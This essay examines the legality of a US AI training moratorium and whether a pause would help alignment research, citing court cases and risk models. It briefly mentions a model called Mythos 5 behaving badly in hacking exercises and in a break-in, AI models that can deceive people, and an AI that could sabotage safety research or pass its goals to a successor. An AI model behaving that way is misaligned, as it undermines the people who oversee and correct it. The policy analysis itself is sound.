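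The best-known lawsuit has settled little. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Its complaint did not mention effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Colorado agreed to delay enforcing the law and then replaced it. The new version may make some or all of the claims moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

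### Why an executive order is not enough

An executive order is the president's instruction to federal officials, so it can displace a state law only if Congress has authorized it to do so. Lawyers with different politics accept this. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) finds no such authorization for AI. In *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, Jipping and Malcolm, who write from the right, also look to legislation to establish where national policy should prevail.

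David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, suggested that the federal government could override state laws under its power over interstate commerce. John Bergmayer of the nonprofit Public Knowledge replied that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time", according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). Sacks was right that Congress could do this, but the Constitution gives the commerce power to Congress, not the president.

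The order also asked two federal regulators to help. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, doubts that either can do much. The Federal Communications Commission regulates telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Courts now also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. The Federal Trade Commission was to argue that some state laws force AI models to give consumers deceptive output. That theory would be hard to use against a moratorium on training, because such a moratorium doesn't require models to produce any output.

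The threat to withhold money could have more effect. Bullock estimates over $21 billion of a federal broadband programme is at stake. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down conditions that tied transport grants to immigration enforcement, partly because Congress had not authorized them. But the broadband statute gives officials more protection from lawsuits, and a state might wait years for its money even if it won. A poorer state might therefore drop a lawful moratorium.

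### The nuclear test applied to AI

Congress had given control of nuclear safety to the federal government, so the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's nuclear moratorium in 1983 as an economic measure rather than a safety measure. Congress has passed no comparable law on AI, so a state legislature could openly cite fear of losing control of the technology as its reason for a moratorium.

Safety would be the better reason for a state to give. Courts have long accepted that states may protect their residents' safety, whereas an economic purpose could look like an attempt to protect local workers or companies from outside competition. A state would gain nothing by copying the economic rationale in California's 1976 committee report, and doing so might help the moratorium's opponents.

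A federal AI statute could reverse this advice. If Congress gave one agency exclusive authority over the safety of models, a state would again need a purpose other than safety. It could cite electricity, water or land use, which would support a halt on data centers more easily than a halt on training. Legislators would also have to expect judges to read their debates for evidence of a safety motive, as they did in the case Vermont lost over its nuclear plant.

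A federal licensing system would not automatically conflict with a state moratorium. An AI company could obey both governments by not training models, just as a utility could obey both by not building reactors. But California's nuclear moratorium also benefited from clauses in the Atomic Energy Act that preserved state powers. If Congress promoted AI development without such a clause, companies would have a stronger argument that a state moratorium obstructed Congress's aims.

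Congress cannot forbid state legislatures to pass laws, as the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). To override state laws, it must regulate private parties, for example by giving companies a right to develop models subject only to federal rules. The House draft paired its limit on the states with federal duties for large developers, which would probably help it withstand a constitutional challenge, depending on the wording.

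### Burdens on interstate commerce

Even when Congress has passed no law, states may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily. Courts infer this limit, called the dormant commerce clause, from Congress's power over trade. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike fails only if its burden is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

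The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that some state AI safety proposals fail this test because they are unlikely to make anyone much safer. Bullock answers that this is a policy judgment for legislators. He relies on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pork from other states. He expects the best-known state laws on frontier AI to survive. But six justices in *Ross* preserved the *Pike* test, and a halt would burden companies far more than the transparency rules Bullock had in mind.

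The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds that online companies can now adapt their products to each state's rules, so challengers need concrete evidence of a burden. This is persuasive for rules about products. It applies less well to training, because a company cannot train a model in one way for California and leave it untrained for Texas. Much would therefore depend on what the state prohibited:

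- A ban on training within the state would regulate local activity, but companies could move the work elsewhere.
- A ban on offering uncertified models to the state's residents would resemble the pork law, and companies could comply by blocking users there.
- A ban on training anywhere in the world by companies that do business in the state would be the hardest to defend, because it would directly control activity outside the state.

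The ban on local training is less obviously vulnerable, but if developers moved the work elsewhere, it would give residents little protection. A judge applying *Pike* might then find that the burden on interstate commerce outweighed that small benefit. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's limit on long trucks after the state failed to show that it made roads much safer. A state could reply that it may address its own part of a problem, and that moving a laboratory takes time and money. California would have a better case than most because several leading laboratories are based there.

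xAI did argue that Colorado was regulating commerce beyond its borders, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Colorado replaced the law before any judge ruled on the argument.

### Free speech and property

Companies could also argue that writing code, training a model or publishing its answers is speech. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) one of them upheld a restriction because it targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed. For such a restriction, the government must show that it serves an important interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and upheld the law on national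 security grounds.

A cap on computing power would probably be the easiest halt to defend, because it applies regardless of what a model says. MIRI's proposed limits on research would be much harder to defend if they stopped scientists from publishing ideas. A ban on models that can deceive people, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, falls between the two because officials would have to judge the content of a model's statements. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is anyone's protected speech.

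In July 2026 xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create realistic intimate images of people from ordinary ones. In September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, which might have helped to show whether a moratorium would be lawful. The company has appealed. A frontier laboratory that sued promptly over a complete halt to its research would have a stronger claim of urgent harm.

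Companies might also demand compensation, arguing that the government had taken their property. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. It also suggested that courts should be especially sceptical of halts lasting more than a year. An AI moratorium might last much longer, but companies could still earn money from existing models and data centers, which would weaken their claim.

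### What Congress would have to write

Congress can regulate economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce, even when it happens locally. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this power let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. Frontier AI companies buy chips across borders and sell to customers in every state, so their work falls well within this power.

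Congress could also leave the release condition fairly general. It must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, but the Supreme Court has found that principle missing in only two cases, both in 1935. A law that halted training until an agency found that developers could reliably control their models would probably meet this standard. A more precise condition would still be useful because, since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges decide for themselves what a statute means, and a judge might define "reliably control" if Congress did not. If violations can lead to prison, the law must also state clearly what it forbids. The Sanders–Casar bill's broad definition of superintelligence might not meet that requirement.

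Outside evaluators could test models and make recommendations, but a government agency should make the finding. The Supreme Court upheld a federal telephone subsidy in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) partly because the private company involved advised the agency but did not control its decisions. A law that ended the halt whenever a private panel of scientists announced a consensus would therefore be legally risky.

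Congress could not copy California's rule that either house of the legislature may reject a favourable finding. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress could instead require the halt to continue until it passes a law accepting the finding. The president could veto that bill, and the halt would then continue unless two-thirds of each house voted to override.

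### The moratorium and the finding

As in the 1983 case, companies could probably challenge the moratorium as soon as it affected their plans, by arguing that the government had no power to impose it. If they accepted the moratorium but thought the certifier had applied it wrongly to their evidence, they would have to wait for an actual refusal before challenging that finding.

| What someone challenges | Likely challenger | What the court would ask | Usual result if the challenger wins |
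|---|---|---|---|
| The moratorium | AI company | Did the government have the power to impose it? | The halt ends |
| A refusal to certify | AI company | Did the certifier follow the law and explain its decision? | The certifier reconsiders |
| Failure to decide | AI company | Does the law require a decision by now? | The certifier must decide |
| A favourable finding | State or advocacy group | Does the evidence support it? | The halt may resume |

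Judges would probably defer to a federal agency that gave good reasons for refusing. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), another nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court said courts should defer most when an expert agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". Whether an AI system will remain under control is that kind of prediction. But the agency would still have to consider the main evidence and explain its conclusion. The NRC lost a case in 2012 because it had not done this. If the president made the finding personally, the ordinary federal rules for reviewing agency decisions would not apply. A challenge to a state certifier's refusal would normally go to that state's courts.

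It is harder to force a certifier to make a decision. Federal courts can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but not to make general progress. If a statute said only that the halt lasts "until the secretary finds" a method safe, the secretary might have no duty that a company could enforce in court. Congress could avoid this by letting developers petition for a finding and requiring an answer within, say, a year. Even then, a court could not fund the work. The NRC has still not decided on Yucca Mountain, despite a statutory deadline and a 2013 court order.

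Opponents of a favourable finding might be unable to sue, because federal courts require a concrete, personal injury and a general fear of AI might not be enough. Even if they sued and won a year later, companies might already have trained the models that the moratorium was meant to prevent. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a waiting period before each finding took effect, so that judges had time to hear an urgent challenge before training resumed.

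## Would an AI moratorium speed up or stall alignment research?

A moratorium could slow alignment research each year and still allow more of it to be finished before dangerous AI arrives. The result would depend largely on what research could continue during the pause and how long governments could enforce it on every serious developer. Nobody has measured either, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 model them.

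### What extra time was worth in 2023 and in 2026

The basic case for a halt is that it would give safety work a chance to catch up with AI capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares the strongest AI a developer has built with the strongest it could build safely. In this model, development is safe only while the first stays below the second. Racing leaves researchers less time to study each level of capability before the next one arrives. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, calls this basic case obvious.

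In 2023, after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, even people who thought AI very dangerous disagreed about whether to stop developing it. Holden Karnofsky, who disclosed a tie to Anthropic, wrote in *We're not ready* that he would have the world pause at once if it were up to him, because even decades might not be enough to prepare. He was less sure about a partial pause. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* accepted that a halt would give researchers more time but warned that it might never end. Other opponents pointed to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and worked mostly on theory and toy experiments.

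Amodei takes a similar view of 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By September 2026 he considered current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. The incidents of that summer support his view, since researchers in 2023 had nothing comparable to Mythos 5's break-in to replay and study.

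This is also a fairly good argument for a halt, because researchers could keep studying today's models after training stopped. Amodei opposes a halt mainly for other reasons, such as his fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

He also disagrees with supporters of a halt about how much time alignment needs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. The group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Lifland also estimates how much time Amodei's measures would buy:

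| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait before a new model may help build the next | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, which Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland's model estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at only two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. On these figures, even the 90-day wait would provide less than half of Amodei's one-year minimum. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could grow over time. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026)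 compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop.

### A worked example

Suppose that solving alignment takes ten units of work, and that without a pause researchers will finish four before dangerous capability arrives. If a four-year pause adds *r* units a year, the total is

4 + 4*r*.

At 1.5 units a year the pause adds six, and the total reaches ten. At 0.5 a year it adds two, and the total is only six. The slower researchers would need a pause of twelve years. (All these numbers are invented.)

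Even the slow pause leaves more work done than no pause. If researchers would normally complete two units a year, they would still finish in time at the slower rate of 1.5. So evidence that a moratorium would reduce the annual output of alignment research does not settle whether the moratorium would help.

The successful case produces exactly the ten units needed, though. It would fall short if the pause collapsed after three years (8.5 units), if AI advanced so quickly after the pause that researchers finished only three of their original four units (nine units), or if the problem turned out to need eleven. The example also assumes that work on today's models will still apply to the dangerous ones.

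### Research while the frontier stands still

Some failures appear only in newer models. If researchers had stopped at the predecessor of Mythos 5, for example, they would have missed how badly Mythos 5 behaved in hacking exercises. But a halt would free a great deal of computing power that researchers could use to study existing models.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models this trade-off using the AI Futures Project's example of a dangerous 18-month stretch with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. At full speed, a company puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger of every later AI model.

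If a 12-month pause at the start adds *m* units of this knowledge each month, the chance of catastrophe becomes

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* = 1.386 × e^(−12*m*) plus 0.01 to 0.02.

The figure 1.386 corresponds to the original 75 per cent, and the small addition represents the danger of running existing models during the pause. The table applies the formula to different uses of the computing power, assuming that development then continues exactly as it would have without the pause.

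| During the 12-month pause | Speed of safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | 75% |
| All computing power serves customers | Half the usual | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its 5 per cent | Usual | 40% |
| Safety research also gets the capability share | 2.16 times the usual | 15% |

Gan set the productivity of safety research so that the third row would match the AI Futures Project's own guess of 40 per cent, and says that nobody has measured the true productivity, so these percentages are not forecasts. The differences between the rows are more informative. The 57 per cent row shows the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes, in which every chip serves customers. Giving safety research eleven times its usual computing power lowers the figure to 15 per cent, even though Gan assumes diminishing returns that make the research only about twice as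 fast.

Gan also tested the argument that researchers need newer models. In one version, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. These assumptions move the best time to begin the pause from the start to about month nine. But waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, only slightly more than the 44.8 points from pausing immediately. Waiting much longer is worse, because three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

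A moratorium meant to help alignment therefore needs an exemption for safety research, and someone has to enforce it. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this difficult, because most research advances both safety and capabilities. It suggests requiring companies to publish the work and having auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using its safety results to improve its frontier models, then adjust the allowance accordingly. Companies could also donate computing power to outside safety groups. The AI Futures Project wants governments to test a minimum safety share of 5 to 20 per cent now, before an emergency forces them to write the rules in a hurry.

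AI systems can do some alignment research themselves, which strengthens the argument for newer models. The AI Futures Project thinks that research time is more useful late in AI development because smarter AIs can help with the work. But an AI that is good enough to do this research may also be good enough to sabotage it, or to train its successor to share its goals. Lifland calls the companies' plans for automated safety research "nebulous" and does not expect them to produce a solution within a year or two. During a halt, companies could run many more copies of existing models on alignment if auditors could check what the copies were working on.

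### Who would want the halt to end?

Like Sweden's utilities, frontier AI companies would want the halt lifted and could do the research needed to lift it. They want to train new models, and they employ many of the people who could solve alignment.

However, a moratorium gives AI companies a motive to solve alignment only if they believe that success would end it. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* reproduces an August 2026 exchange between a supporter of a pause and antra, a contributor at the group Anima Labs. In antra's view, politics would make lifting a pause "virtually impossible", and rational companies would foresee this and do better to spend their money on lobbying. The supporter became more wary of a pause but still thought that people could design good incentives in advance. Publishing a standard of proof and setting a deadline for the certifier's answer would be useful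 first steps.

AI companies would also be under less pressure than a reactor owner who could not load fuel, because they could keep selling their existing models. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the world should have the option to pause so that alignment research can keep up, and remarks that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. A company with the best model on the market might not be in much of a hurry to resume development.

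Those sales would also pay for research. A commenter on *Anthropic’s pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a story in which Anthropic stops alone, predicts that the company's safety research would basically collapse because it could no longer afford the computing power. That is a serious objection to stopping alone, but under a general halt, customers could leave for a competitor's newer model only if its developer were outside the halt.

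Funding would still be less secure under a moratorium than it is now. Martin notes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in September 2026 after industry leaders called for a slowdown. Investors who had paid for rapid growth might stop financing new chips, and some researchers might leave for countries without a moratorium. Others could move from capability research to alignment, since the two overlap so much.

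How much a company can sell also depends on how cautious the rules are. Gan compares two plans that put safety research first and then resume development, both designed to keep the monthly risk below about 1.6 per cent per company. The more cautious plan gives customers no computing power for 30 months and leaves a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The other stops serving customers for 7.5 months and leaves an 8 per cent chance, and customers lose about 4 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. Under either plan, a company might need outside money to get through the months without sales.

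A moratorium on the whole field would also create a free-rider problem, because a breakthrough that ended it would free every company, including those that had contributed nothing. If five companies shared the gain equally, each would get only a fifth of the value of its own research, and might wait for the others to pay. Sweden's nuclear utilities avoided this by setting up a joint project. AI companies could do the same, or a law could make them pay into a common fund.

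The same commercial motive would also encourage companies to submit weak evidence, which is usually cheaper than good evidence and just as valuable to them if it wins a favourable finding. Sweden's inspectorate accepted weak evidence at Sternö. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to press risk assessors to find their systems safe, and thinks it would be hard to build an institution that could withstand this pressure. Commercial pressure would therefore help alignment only if the certifier could recognise weak evidence and was willing to reject it.

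### Chips and ideas that pile up

Companies might keep buying chips during a halt. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power could cause a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ended. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow 256-fold during a four-year pause.

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because the company would resume with more computing power and spend less time at the dangerous intermediate levels. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the risk, because an already dangerous model would be running during the pause. The model assumes that a given advance is equally dangerous however quickly it happens. People who fear a sudden jump believe that faster advances are more dangerous, and if they are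 right, the benefit of an early pause could disappear.

A limit on the pace of AI development after the moratorium would be a better safeguard. In Gan's model, a company that had paused for a year would need only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to match its original pace. It could use the rest for safety or for customers.

Governments could also limit the growth of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) used OpenAI's spending forecasts to estimate that, with slower growth, AI that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, even without a ban on training. The estimate assumes that AI does not greatly accelerate its own development. Amodei says this acceleration began in mid-2026, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

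Better methods would also keep appearing. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past advances and counted how many had used little enough computing power to fit under various caps. It concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow such advances dramatically, though caps 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025 might have some effect. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall 81-fold during a four-year pause, and inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters by the end.

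### China and other developers outside the halt

Alignment work by the companies that paused may be of little use if a less careful developer reaches dangerous capability first. In the worked example, if that happened two years into the pause, the total would be seven units at most.

The US government's objection is mainly about rivalry. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council in September that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development". The day before, President Trump had said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology as the country tried to win the race with China. Anthropic also argues that democracies must stay ahead.

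*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that safety advocates' concrete demands would weaken the United States' position in the race by only 1 or 2 per cent, and that most people who want a full pause want China to join it. The small effect is a good defence of testing and reporting rules, but the estimate doesn't apply to an American halt that China ignores.

For that case, the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because many Chinese advances come from American algorithms and training on the output of American models. A halt by the United States alone would therefore gain about a year. In the worked example, one year at the faster rate brings the total to only 5.5 units.

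An agreement with China could last longer, but it might become harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader, so it needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a follower that cheats can catch up faster, and by the end of the second year it would need less than six months. The leader then has less time to respond, and both sides need more expensive monitoring. The table shows how long cooperation would remain worthwhile for both.

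| Terms of the agreement | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| Basic case | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |

None of these lasts the four years the worked example needs. Gan assumed what each country would gain and lose, so the months are only illustrative. The mechanism is more persuasive, and it suggests that a treaty should limit the number of chips as well as their use. It also means that shared safety research could help keep a pause going, since countries that benefit from it have more to lose by cheating.

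In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra doubts that any halt on training could last more than three or four years without someone defecting. A country usually has to reveal a weapon for it to deter anyone, but an AI system is useful even if nobody else knows it exists.

Amodei thinks a limit on speed would be easier to agree on than a halt. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He thinks a speed limit would be harder to negotiate than a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. So far the two governments have discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security, which falls far short of allowing inspections of each other's data centers.

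Lifland thinks the United States should pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the lead. This would limit the damage if the attempt failed. But if the attempt gained only a year, researchers in the worked example would have to finish six units of work in that time, which is four times the faster of the two rates.
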